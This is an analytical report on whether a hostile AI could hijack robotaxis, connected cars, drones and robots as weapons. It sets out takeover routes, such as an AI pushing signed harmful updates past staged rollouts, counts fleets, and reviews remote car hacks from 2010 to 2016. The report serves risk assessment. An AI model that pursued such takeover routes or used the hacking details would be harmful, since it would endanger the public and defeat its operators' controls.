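# Could a hostile AI turn civilian robots, drones and self-driving vehicles into weapons?

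## The threat and the questions an assessment must answer

Many machines that move among people now keep a wireless connection to servers run by their makers or operators. Robotaxis (driverless taxis), most new cars, delivery drones and some robots receive new software through that connection. Some also receive orders through it, such as where to go, when to pull over or whether to run at all. A fleet is a group of machines from one maker or operator that share software and connect to the same servers. Someone who controls a car fleet's servers might gain control of thousands of cars at once.

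The attacker could be a criminal, a government or an AI system. A hostile AI is an AI system pursuing aims that include harming people, whether or not anyone directed it to. A hijacked machine is a civilian machine under the control of someone other than its owner or operator. The worry is that a hostile AI could hijack a great many machines at once and use them as weapons.

Companies routinely change how every vehicle in a fleet behaves from one place, and an intruder would want the same power. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, one because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and one because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), each recall appears to cover the whole US fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Nobody had to bring the cars to a workshop.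 Software had helped Waymo solve one of the problems before it filed the notice, and for the time being the company has dealt with the other, the closed lanes, by stopping all its cars from driving on freeways. The taxis stayed in service (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

### How a car receives software and orders

A conventional modern car contains about a hundred small computers, or control units, each running one function such as braking, steering or the entertainment screen. Wires join them into an internal network, and a central gateway passes messages between its parts. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes newer designs in which a few more powerful controllers each handle all the sensors and motors in one zone of the car and report to a central computer. In these cars, software turns a decision to brake into a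 signal to the brakes. The zone controller gathers readings from nearby sensors and sends them to the central computer, which works out the braking force and sends back a command. The zone controller then converts that command into an electrical signal to the brakes.

The same central computer connects to the maker's servers through a modem called the telematics control unit. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also lists Bluetooth, cellular, satellite and Wi-Fi modems among the systems a car uses to communicate externally. When the bureau drew up restrictions on Chinese and Russian car technology, it identified telematics as one of the main ways a foreign adversary could exploit a car's data and its "actuation systems", the parts that make it move (*Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, 2025).

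An over-the-air update is new software sent to a machine over a wireless network rather than installed at a workshop. Sghaier and colleagues describe the usual process, in which a parts supplier writes the software, the carmaker combines it with the rest of the car's code and uploads the result to its cloud servers, and each car downloads and installs it. Earlier wireless updates often changed only subsystems such as entertainment, but in newer designs they can also add or change driving functions.

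The Drive reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, advises makers to protect software updates, the servers that hold them, their transmission to the car and their installation on board, and to consider threats from insiders as well as outsiders. One common protection is code signing, a cryptographic mark that lets a machine check who issued software before installing it. Code signing blocks a stranger's software but not harmful software that the maker has signed, which is an important gap if the suspect is an AI working for the maker.

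### Three routes to control

**Breaking into single machines.** An intruder can find a flaw in one model of car and exploit it remotely, as researchers did with a Jeep in 2015. Other cars with the same software usually have the same flaw, so the break-in may work on them too. In July 2015, NHTSA used its enforcement powers to recall almost 1.5 million vehicles over security flaws, according to its *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Modern Vehicles*.

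Break-ins can also spread to many cars without the intruder choosing each one. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) tested a scenario in which a driver installs an app from the car's own app store and the app contains a hidden way in. The test succeeded, and the paper concludes that attackers could compromise a large number of vehicles this way. It describes lasting access to the infotainment unit, the computer behind the central screen. An assessment of physical harm must also establish whether an attacker could get from that unit to controls such as the brakes.

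**Taking over the servers or the update system.** An intruder can target the computers that already send the cars commands, instead of the cars themselves. Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* describes how, in March 2017, Jason Hughes, a Tesla enthusiast who reported security flaws to the company for rewards, gained control of the server through which Tesla exchanged commands and diagnostic data with its customers' cars. Hughes could get information about any car in the fleet and send it commands. The article's writer gave him the identification number of his own Model S, and Hughes told him exactly where it was. Then, while on the phone to Tesla's head of software security, Hughes sat at home in North Carolina and moved a Tesla in California.

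Hughes could not have done much more than that. Although he was an outsider with nearly complete control of Tesla's fleet, the cars could do very little by remote command in 2017. The command he used belonged to a feature that moved an empty Tesla forward or backward a few dozen feet, for getting in and out of tight spaces. Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and the rest within days, and paid Hughes $50,000. Self-driving cars accept a much wider range of commands. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, seems to have had this in mind a few months later when he told a meeting of US governors that a "fleet-wide hack" was one of the biggest concerns for autonomous vehicles. SC Media's *Elon Musk* also reported the remark. Musk gave the example of a prankster sending every autonomous Tesla to Rhode Island.

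**A hostile AI could be the system that writes a fleet's software or drives its machines.** It would then have no need to break in. Its code would be released through the proper channel with the proper signature, and if it did the driving, it would already have the controls. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the spread of general AI models into robots and vehicles, including models that take in images and written instructions and output movements. These machines inherit the weaknesses of the underlying models, such as vulnerability to jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model disregards its safety rules.

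Perlo and colleagues divide physical harm into purposeful and accidental. They class harm by malicious people as purposeful, and misaligned behavior, where an AI pursues something its designers did not intend, as accidental, along with hardware faults. A hostile AI fits neither class well, because the harm would be deliberate even if no person wanted it. This matters because measures against accidents are designed on the assumption that nothing is trying to evade them. A staged rollout, for example, sends an update to a small share of a fleet first and widens only if nothing goes wrong. It is good at catching honest mistakes but should be less good at catching harmful code whose author knew about the rollout.

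An AI outside the company would have to get in through the same openings as a human intruder. It might find them faster, but it could not get into a server that has none.

### Stopping, misbehaving and steering at people

Whether an intruder can use a machine as a weapon depends largely on what they can make it do. Accounts of car hacking often treat control of a car as if it were enough to make the car a weapon.

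Making driverless cars stop is the least demanding attack, because they are already designed to halt when they cannot continue. Thousands of halted cars could block a city's streets and delay ambulances, and people could die as a result, even though the cars would not have struck anyone.

Misbehaving covers machines that drive badly or break rules without aiming at anybody. Fleets sometimes do this without an intruder. The recall documents that Rivers cites list eight incidents of Waymo cars in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, 2026, then three more on November 9. No collisions or injuries occurred, but California's motor vehicle department still judged the company's driverless freeway driving an imminent hazard to public safety. An intruder could presumably cause such behavior far more often. Musk's procession to Rhode Island would also belong in this category.

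Steering machines at people requires much more than stopping them. The intruder must control steering and speed together, defeat any onboard collision-prevention systems, and keep this up while the machine finds people to hit. Evidence that someone can stop a car remotely is therefore weak evidence that they can do this. Safety features can also add risk, because a computer that can brake automatically can do so against the driver's wishes. NHTSA has warned that technologies able to intervene in the control of a car, including automatic emergency braking, could increase cybersecurity risks.

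### Where the idea comes from

People who study risks from AI were discussing this possibility before robotaxis carried many passengers. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a post on the web forum LessWrong titled *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. MIRI asked how an AI confined to an internet-connected computer might gain command of substantial physical resources, using technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years, or by 2029. It welcomed partial suggestions and gave the example of taking control of a self-driving car over the internet, commenting only that "probably that could be useful in some schemes".

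In the replies, one commenter went further and imagined an AI that gets into a developer's computer at a large software company and pushes out an update that gives the AI control of every computer that installs it. This is the server route, though the commenter was thinking of office and home computers, not vehicles. Others disliked the whole exercise. One called it a request for scary stories and said that a real analysis would begin with a couple of pages on the available technology, what the AI needs to run, and what its goals are.

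That complaint is fair, and a reply elsewhere in the thread shows how to address it. The malicious program Stuxnet allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The commenter observed that this was still far from useful control, since nobody could use Stuxnet to run the Iranian program and build bombs. Similarly, being able to make a car stop is far from being able to make it pursue people.

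*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gave the best-known statement of the fleet problem four years later. The report had 26 authors and drew on a 2017 Oxford workshop of specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. It warned that one attack could cause simultaneous failures "on an otherwise implausible scale" if a single AI system on a central server controlled many robots, or if many robots ran identical AI systems and met the same stimulus. In the second case, the attacker doesn't need access to the server, because a doctored stop sign that fools one car should also fool others running the same system. Engineers call both cases correlated failure, meaning that many machines fail together because they share software, servers or surroundings.

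The argument is sound, but it does not extend to a hostile AI turning taxis on pedestrians. The worst case in this passage is an attack on a server directing autonomous weapons. Elsewhere, the paper mentions attacks that make autonomous vehicles crash and a service robot hacked remotely to carry out an attack indoors. But it covers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases where an individual or organization deploys or compromises the AI, which excludes an AI acting for itself. The passage does support the claim that shared control makes failures large, whoever causes them.

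They also saw that centralization helps defenders. Their example is the spam filter, which protects everyone better because one company runs it for a huge number of users. But centralization also means more harm if somebody compromises the central system.

In the World Economic Forum's *3 ways AI could threaten our world*, Peter Stone, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, took the warning seriously but denied that it was new or peculiar to self-driving cars. He said that turning every traffic signal in a city green at once would cause a disaster, and that a fairly centralized electricity grid likewise exposes people to large blackouts. He recommended stronger security, backup capacity and less centralized decisions. His comparison works well for attacks that make vehicles stop or misbehave, but less well for attacks that steer them, because a traffic light cannot move and drivers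 who see a truck coming through the junction can brake whatever the light shows.

### Five questions

Whether the danger is large depends on five things, which can be investigated more or less separately:

1. How many machines are there?
2. Can one party command many of them?
3. What can commands force the machines to do?
4. How much harm does each machine do?
5. How long and how widely could it continue?

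For deaths from machines striking people, the answers multiply. Let *N* be the number of machines, *c* the share of them that one party can command at once, *f* the share of those that commands can force into hitting people, *h* the deaths that each such machine causes per hour, and *T* the number of hours. Then, roughly:

deaths ≈ *N* × *c* × *f* × *h* × *T*

The total is a product, so if any factor is close to zero, the total is too, however large the others are. In the Tesla case of 2017, *c* was near one and *f* was near zero. Multiplying also compounds errors. If each of the five estimates were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 243. Small differences between estimates therefore mean little here, and the main task is to find out whether any factor is close to zero.

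The factors also affect one another. People would leave the streets once they understood what was happening, so *h* should fall as *T* grows. The server that raises *c* may also shorten *T*, because the owner can use it to repair or shut down the whole fleet, as Tesla did within hours. But an intruder who had locked the owner out of the server would control the shutdown too, and stopping the machines would then require another way to reach them.

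## Counting the machines that can be commanded from afar

The number of machines that someone could command from afar might range from about 10,000 to 876 million, depending on what one counts. There are roughly 10,000 robotaxis. The research firm Berg Insight estimates that 338 million cars worldwide had a working built-in mobile connection at the end of 2025. Another research firm, Transforma Insights, estimates that there were 876 million "connected vehicles" on the same date.

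A single total would therefore mislead, because it would be almost entirely ordinary cars that have a modem and a human driver. Multiplying that total by the harm a robotaxi could do would produce a frightening number with no meaning. It makes more sense to sort the machines by what a remote party could do with them:

1. Merely connected machines exchange data with a server and may obey a few simple orders, such as unlocking the doors.
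2. Updatable machines also install new software over the air, sometimes including the software that drives them.
3. Some machines can move with nobody aboard, even if a person usually drives them or stands nearby.
4. Some already move unattended among the public every day, because that is their job.

Most machines in a later class also belong to the earlier ones. One exception is a factory robot that moves by itself but has no link to anything outside the building.

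### Connected cars

Berg Insight's figure of 338.0 million covers cars with "embedded connectivity", meaning a factory-installed modem. Carmakers shipped 72.6 million such cars in 2025, or 83% of all new cars.

Transforma's figure is more than two and a half times as large and seems unlikely to measure the same thing. At the 2025 rate, makers would need 12 years to ship 876 million connected cars, and they shipped fewer in earlier years. Transforma counts "vehicle head units", its term for factory-fitted connectivity, and uses both "connections" and "connected cars" for its 2035 forecast of 2.1 billion. It may be using a broader definition of connection, or counting some cars more than once.

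Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast* estimates that 362.44 million cars had a built-in cellular module in 2024, or 20.53% of all cars on the road. That implies a total of about 1.77 billion cars in 2024, fewer than the 2.1 billion connected cars that Transforma expects in 2035.

This estimate is also well above Berg's 286.6 million for the same year. The gap seems to come from how each source treats inactive cars. Berg counted subscribers in 2024 and the "active" base in 2025, while the *Connected Car Forecast* discusses inactive connected cars as a source of new revenue for mobile networks. A car whose subscription lapses may drop out of Berg's count with its modem still in place. An attacker probably could not reach a modem that no network serves, so Berg's narrower figure is the better one here.

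The US figures are older. Statista's *Size of the global connected car fleet in 2021* put the country's connected cars at about 84 million in 2021 and forecast more than 305 million in 2035. Interpolating between those figures, assuming steady growth, gives an estimate of 130 to 165 million by the end of 2026, though this relies on a five-year-old forecast.

It is less clear how many of these cars can install new driving software over the air. The worldwide number is at most 338 million, and must be well below that, because many older connected cars accept updates only to their screens and maps, if they accept any. The share that can update their driving software should rise as newer designs replace these older cars.

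Forecasters have tended to underestimate the growth of connected cars. In 2021, ABI Research's *Basic Telematics Services* expected makers to ship 70 million connected vehicles in 2027, over 73% of the total. By Berg Insight's count, makers passed both marks in 2025, two years early. Berg's own *Number of Connected Cars with Embedded OEM Telematics Systems* (2025) forecast growth of 13% a year from the end of 2024, which implied about 324 million cars at the end of 2025. The actual figure was 338 million, although the change from "subscribers" to "active installed base" may explain part of the gap.

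The current forecasts for 2030 are 583.1 million cars from Berg and 841.21 million from Electronics Media. The second is more than 40% higher, mostly because the forecasts start from different counts and partly because they assume different growth, about 11.5% a year against 15%. Neither gives much indication of how many of the cars will be able to drive themselves.

### Cars that can steer themselves

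Cars with driver assistance fall between the classes. A car that can steer, brake and accelerate under a driver's supervision already has the parts it needs to move with nobody aboard. Software is part of what keeps a person in the seat, for example by checking that the driver is paying attention. Whether new software alone could remove the need for a driver depends on the model.

Tesla has sold several million cars, which it updates over the air. Most can steer themselves under supervision, and some can also move short distances with no one inside, using the feature that Hughes exploited in 2017. These cars belong in the third class, at least in a limited sense, and they outnumber robotaxis by hundreds to one.

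Other carmakers are adding similar systems, often bought from a specialist. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock exchange filing by a Chinese self-driving company, reports that it had delivered more than 100,000 units of its WRD 3.0 driver-assistance system by the end of September 2026. That is more than 40 times the number of robotaxis WeRide has in service. Three car models with the system had recently gone on sale, and WeRide had won contracts for ten more that quarter.

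Simpler systems that turn the steering wheel to nudge a car back into its lane are far more common, with at least tens of millions in use. But a car that can correct its position between two painted lines can't necessarily find its way down a street, so counting it with the Teslas would repeat the mistake of combining different machines in a single total.

### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are the best-counted machines in the fourth class. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars as of October 19, 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The late-November recalls covered 4,488. The difference may come partly from growth and partly from the recalls including every car with the software, even those not carrying passengers that week.

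Waymo does not usually publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, passed on a breakdown that Bloomberg compiled on September 1:

| Region | Cars | Operating area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
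| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | dozens each | 50 to 60 each |

Herger puts Waymo's fleet at 3,800 cars or more. Over half were in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so an attack through Waymo's servers would reach cars across the country, but its effects would be very uneven. Los Angeles had roughly seven cars per square mile of service area, Phoenix had between one and two, and most of the country had none.

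Many of these cars are empty at any given moment, with nobody aboard to notice a problem or ask the car to stop. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed figures from the state's regulator and found that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Waymo has grown quickly over the past year, but much more slowly than its plans call for. A federal query into its December 2025 software recall covers 2,895 vehicles (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*), which is roughly the size of its fleet at that time. By June 2026, another recall covered nearly 4,000 (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). These figures suggest that Waymo added about 1,100 vehicles in six months.

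Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To meet the first target, it would have to add about 3,500 cars in the last five weeks of 2026, more than twice what it added in the previous twelve months. That looks very unlikely, unless the target includes cars that have arrived but are not yet in service. Waymo planned to have imported 5,100 vehicles from the Chinese maker Zeekr by the end of 2026 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). After delivery, each vehicle still needs Waymo's sensors and somewhere to charge.

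The target of 20,000 Waymo cars depends on supply. Hyundai has spoken of building "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo, but very few had appeared on the roads by October. The US government has also banned imports of Chinese cars with connected or autonomous software. A reasonable estimate for the end of 2027 is probably 8,000 to 20,000 Waymo cars, with the top of that range reached only if everything goes to plan.

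Chinese companies run fleets of similar size. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), another stock exchange filing, reports 2,768 robotaxis on September 30, 2026, and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. Pony AI (2026) had reported 1,975 in August, so it added nearly 800 in a short time. It needs about 730 more to meet its target, which looks reachable, unlike Waymo's.

WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis on October 31, about 600 of them in the Middle East. Three months earlier it had just over 1,800, according to *小马智行* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

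Baidu's Apollo Go is the large gap in the count. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that Baidu did not disclose the size of its fleet with its latest results. According to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), the cars drove about 34 million kilometers autonomously in the third quarter, and the service had reached 30 cities by October. Assuming each car covered 200 to 300 kilometers a day, that distance would require about 1,200 to 1,850 cars. This estimate would miss cars that sat idle. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan, for instance, stopped taking paying customers after many of its cars halted in late March, and it has only partly resumed.

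In the United States, Tesla began driverless rides in 2025 but is not close to Waymo's scale, according to Stumpf. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is also much smaller than Waymo.

Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide together have about 9,550 robotaxis. Adding a guess for Baidu's fleet and an allowance for smaller ones gives perhaps 11,000 or 12,000 worldwide. There are about 30,000 connected cars for each robotaxi.

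### Trucks, drones and robots

Figures for machines other than robotaxis are much less precise. Unless a company is named as the source, the numbers that follow are order-of-magnitude estimates, good enough only to distinguish a class of thousands of machines from a class of millions.

Driverless vehicles that carry goods or clean streets are a growing part of the fourth class. WeRide had about 4,100 self-driving vehicles in October 2026, and about 1,800 of them were not robotaxis. Its other products include small buses and street sweepers. Pony AI has put a new generation of heavy trucks into mass production and is making light driverless trucks for deliveries in China's largest cities. Probably no more than a few thousand heavy trucks run on public roads with nobody aboard. Small driverless parcel vans in Chinese cities are more numerous and may already outnumber robotaxis.

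People have bought millions of consumer drones, but at any given time most are in storage with flat batteries. An attacker could command only the few that were switched on and connected to a network. There are hundreds of thousands of crop-spraying drones, but they mostly fly over fields, away from crowds. Delivery drones routinely fly over towns, but there are far fewer of them, probably thousands.

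Several million industrial robots work in factories, but most are arms bolted to the floor, so they hardly count as machines that could seek people out. Warehouse robots move around, and Amazon alone has about a million, but they stay inside buildings where only staff are at risk.

Humanoid robots add very little to the total for now. Makers shipped about 10,000 in 2025 and probably more in 2026, and many went to laboratories, factories and exhibitions. Even if shipments doubled every year from the 2025 level, they would take about a decade to reach ten million a year.

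### How many machines answer to one party

To an attacker, the size of the largest fleet matters more than the size of the class. Robotaxis are highly concentrated. Waymo has nearly half of the cars that the three companies with published figures run. Its fix for cars that passed stopped school buses was on the whole fleet by November 17, 2025. (Most of the incidents that regulators are now examining happened after that date, so reaching every car does not guarantee that a change works as intended.)

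Counting by owner would hide some of this concentration. WeRide's partners abroad pay for the cars and run the service, while WeRide supplies the driving technology and remote support. Passengers in Austin and Atlanta order a Waymo through Uber. In each case several companies are involved, but one supplies the driving software, so the cars should count as one fleet. The same goes for driver assistance, where a supplier such as WeRide may update cars from competing brands.

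Drone manufacturing is probably the most concentrated of all, since one Chinese company, DJI, makes most of the world's consumer drones and a large share of its crop-spraying drones.

Connected cars are spread over many makers, but the biggest makers each sell roughly a tenth of the world's new cars. A tenth of the 338 million connected cars is about 34 million, although a large group may run separate servers for its brands and regions. An attacker who controlled such a maker's servers and could force one in a thousand of its cars to drive dangerously would have 34,000 cars, about three times the number of robotaxis in the world. If ordinary cars can't be forced to drive dangerously, the relevant number is Waymo's 4,488 robotaxis. The size of the threat on the road therefore depends much more on what commands can make an ordinary car do than on how fast robotaxi companies grow.

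| Class | Machines | Number | Date | Source | Level of remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merely connected | Cars worldwide | 338.0 million | End of 2025 | Berg Insight | Data and simple orders |
| Merely connected | Cars in the US | about 84 million | 2021 | Statista | Data and simple orders |
| Updatable | Cars worldwide | below 338 million | End of 2025 | Ceiling from Berg Insight | New software, sometimes for driving |
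| Able to move empty, in part | Tesla cars | several million | 2026 | Rough estimate | Updates to steering and braking software |
| Able to move empty, in part | Cars with WeRide's assistance system | over 100,000 | September 2026 | WeRide | Software that steers under supervision |
| Able to move empty | Consumer drones | millions | 2026 | Rough estimate | Updates, and flight when switched on |
| Able to move empty | Crop-spraying drones | hundreds of thousands | 2026 | Rough estimate | Updates and automatic flight |
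| Able to move, away from the public | Amazon's warehouse robots | about a million | 2026 | Rough estimate | Central direction inside buildings |
| Able to move, mostly away from the public | Humanoids | about 10,000 shipped | 2025 | Rough estimate | Varies by model |
| Unattended in public | Waymo robotaxis | 4,488 | November 2026 | Rivers | Updates, routes and orders to stop |
| Unattended in public | Pony AI robotaxis | 2,768 | September 2026 | Pony AI | As for Waymo |
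| Unattended in public | WeRide robotaxis | over 2,300 | October 2026 | WeRide | As for Waymo |
| Unattended in public | Apollo Go robotaxis | perhaps 1,200 to 1,850 | Third quarter of 2026 | Estimate from distance in 杨 | As for Waymo |
| Unattended in public | WeRide's other vehicles | about 1,800 | October 2026 | WeRide | As for Waymo |
| Unattended in public | Heavy driverless trucks | a few thousand at most | 2026 | Rough estimate | As for Waymo |
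| Unattended in public | Delivery drones | probably thousands | 2026 | Rough estimate | Updates and flight orders |

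## Checking the ways in: remote takeovers of cars from 2010 to 2026

Security researchers have repeatedly operated parts of ordinary cars from far away. Whether this makes millions of connected cars dangerous depends on how close the intruder had to get first, which controls responded, how fast the car was going and how many other cars had the same flaw.

### General Motors, 2010 and 2011

In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that someone connected to a car's internal network could override its computers and apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did. Critics replied that this proved little, because a person with that access could cut the brake lines.

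The two groups answered the objection a year later. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues broke into a mass-produced sedan without touching it, through mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the CD player, Bluetooth and the car's built-in phone connection. The phone connection mattered most because it worked at any distance and gave the driver no sign of the attack.

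Once inside, they could do nearly anything except steer. According to a Wired article quoted by the University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE, 2015), the attack could engage the brakes at high speed or disable them altogether. It could not control the steering because computers did not yet operate it in most cars of the time.

The paper did not name the car, but SC Magazine's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw that allowed remote control* identifies it as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala with OnStar, the General Motors system for emergency calls and remote services. Millions of GM vehicles had the same generation of OnStar and the same flaw. The researchers told GM and the regulator privately in 2010, and the company tried several times to fix the problem and failed. GM finally fixed it by sending new software over the cellular network between November 2014 and early 2015,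 according to the Wired report that Emptywheel's *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA* quotes. The researchers had used the same connection to break in, but GM could not update its cars over it in 2010.

In a small test directly relevant to fleets, Checkoway and colleagues also broke into two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and sent a single command, which both cars obeyed at the same moment. For safety, the command only made the audio systems chime. The same channel could carry other messages to a car's internal network, so it could presumably have delivered a command to brake too. But the team had to break into each car separately first, and making two cars chime is weak evidence of how thousands of moving cars would respond.

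They did consider an attack in which large numbers of cars lose their brakes at once, and called such threats "highly speculative" because nobody had experience of them. They preferred to study theft and eavesdropping, where the motive is obvious. They also left open to what extent the attack would work on a maker's other models.

### The Jeep, 2015

The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took up the work with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. They showed they could turn the steering wheel of a car with automatic parking or lane-keeping, because those features let a computer control the steering. Their equipment was inside the car, and Toyota responded that the important thing was to prevent wireless attacks from outside.

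So they looked for a car they could take over wirelessly. They compared the designs of many models and picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, one of three that seemed to offer many ways in, few internal barriers and plenty of computer-operated features. It was also within their budget. The Jeep was one of the easiest targets they could find, so its weaknesses were less typical of the average car of 2015 than the publicity suggested.

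Valasek and Miller (2015) report in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* that they could break in remotely with only a device on the network of Sprint, the phone company that connected the cars. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, could reach the Jeep in St. Louis. Nobody had to alter the car beforehand, and the driver did not have to do anything. But the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, noted in *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015) that the attack depended on Sprint.

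The hackers' control over the car was much patchier than their ability to reach it. With a Wired reporter at the wheel, they disabled the transmission, and the reporter had to stop and restart the car to restore it (CERT/CC repeats this in its official note on the flaw). *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the reporter as saying that, at lower speeds, they could also shut off the engine, slam on the brakes or disable them. When they disabled the brakes, the reporter ended up in a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

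These limits came from the car's own design. Most of the control units ignored the powerful commands meant for mechanics once the car was moving faster than about 5 to 10 miles an hour. The Jeep also switched off its collision-prevention and parking systems when they received contradictory commands, whereas a Toyota Prius had followed whichever command came more often.

A year later the pair overcame some of these limits, including the low-speed limit. They made the same Jeep turn sharply at speed on a country road, and could also make it accelerate or brake hard. This time they were studying the car's internal commands rather than a new way in from outside. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) points out that the pair had left the 2015 security fix off the car, and that the attack would be extremely difficult in practice.

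#### How many cars had the flaw

Valasek and Miller estimated the number of vulnerable cars without attacking them. They scanned Sprint's network and found 2,695 vehicles that seemed to have the flaw, of which only 21 were duplicates. Ecologists count fish using the same reasoning, since rarely catching the same fish twice implies that the lake holds many more. This method gave an estimate of 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles.

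The true figure was 1,416,903 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017). The recall included Ram pickups and several Dodge and Chrysler cars because each had one of two radio models. The pair conceded that their estimate was "a bit low". But a scan can find only cars that are switched on and connected, so their lower figure may be closer to the number an intruder could have reached at any one time.

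Neither figure is the number of cars Valasek and Miller could have driven off the road. All 1.4 million had the flaw in the radio, but the pair demonstrated physical control on a Cherokee. Each model might need different commands, and they had earlier spent a year working out the right ones for a Ford and a Toyota.

They also concluded that somebody could write a program that spread from car to car by itself, since an infected car could search for others with the flaw and no driver had to do anything. They did not write one, and begged their readers not to either. For fleets, this is the most worrying passage in their paper, because an attacker with such a program would not have to break into cars one at a time. The conclusion is a judgment by two people who knew the system well, not an experimental result.

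#### How the company closed it

The researchers first told Fiat Chrysler about the underlying flaw in October 2014, and in May 2015 they added that attackers could reach it over the cellular network. The company released a software fix on July 16, 2015. Owners had to install it from a USB drive or visit a dealer, so most cars would stay vulnerable for months.

Sprint could act much faster. It blocked the attack's route on July 22, according to the recall report, or on July 23, according to FCA US's *Statement* (2015). This protected every car from long-range attack at once, without owners having to do anything. There was still a risk at a range of about 30 meters, which the company thought applied to the roughly 3% of owners who paid for a Wi-Fi hotspot in the car.

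The recall itself took two years. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows how slowly the physical fix spread:

| Report filed | Vehicles fixed | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

No one seems to have used the flaw to hurt anybody. When NHTSA opened its own inquiry into the recall, it had no complaints, crashes or injuries on record. Fiat Chrysler argued that the attack had required extensive technical knowledge, a long time and physical access to a vehicle. The company and Valasek and Miller can both be right about physical access, because the two men needed a Jeep to develop the attack but could then use it on another Jeep without touching it.

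Miller (2019), who was by then working on security for the self-driving company Cruise, recalls in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* that his team successfully attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times, and that the car never reported a problem to Chrysler. The attack left almost no evidence. A carmaker in that position would probably first learn of a mass attack from the police or the news, which would delay any request to a phone company to block it.

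### Tesla, 2016

In September 2016, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, took control of parts of a Tesla Model S. The lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016) reports that the car was unmodified and had the latest software, and that the attack worked whether the car was parked or being driven.

Keen's video shows the team folding the mirrors while the driver changes lanes, opening the trunk and applying the brakes. Headlines emphasized the brakes, which the researchers operated from 12 miles away, but the car was moving slowly around a car park when it stopped (The Register, 2016). The demonstration did not include steering.

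The 12-mile figure is also a little misleading. Tesla said in a statement, which Sophos reprinted, that the attack worked only if someone was using the car's web browser and the car was near the attacker's equipment. HotHardware's *Tesla Issues OTA Security Update After Hackers Wirelessly Engage Model S Brakes* explains that the car had to join a compromised Wi-Fi hotspot. So the equipment had to be close to the car during the break-in, but not afterwards. Keen's later paper, *Free Fall Hacking Tesla From Wireless To CAN Bus* (Nie, Liu and Du, 2017), says the attack could enter over Wi-Fi or cellular, which is broader than Tesla's version. Tesla had an obvious interest in the narrower version, but it was also describing the attack that Keen had demonstrated.

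Keen confirmed the flaw on several versions of the Model S and thought it reasonable to assume that other Teslas had it too (Fortune (2016)). Tesla sent out a fix over the air within ten days, whereas GM had taken almost five years.

That fix included code signing for the gateway between the touchscreen computer and the rest of the car. Keen had been able to reprogram the gateway because it didn't check where new code came from, and the Jeep's gateway had the same weakness. If the Jeep's gateway had made that check, Miller doubts that he and Valasek would have gone on to reach the brakes. They would have published only a break-in to the screen and radio.

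### Other makes, and a thin record

*0 Days And Mitigations Roadways To Exploit And Secure Connected BMW Cars* (2019) reports that combining flaws in different parts of the car made a remote attack on several connected BMW models feasible over a wide area, and that the attack could have reached the cars' internal networks. This makes it hard to dismiss the earlier cases, which involved other brands, as the carelessness of one or two companies.

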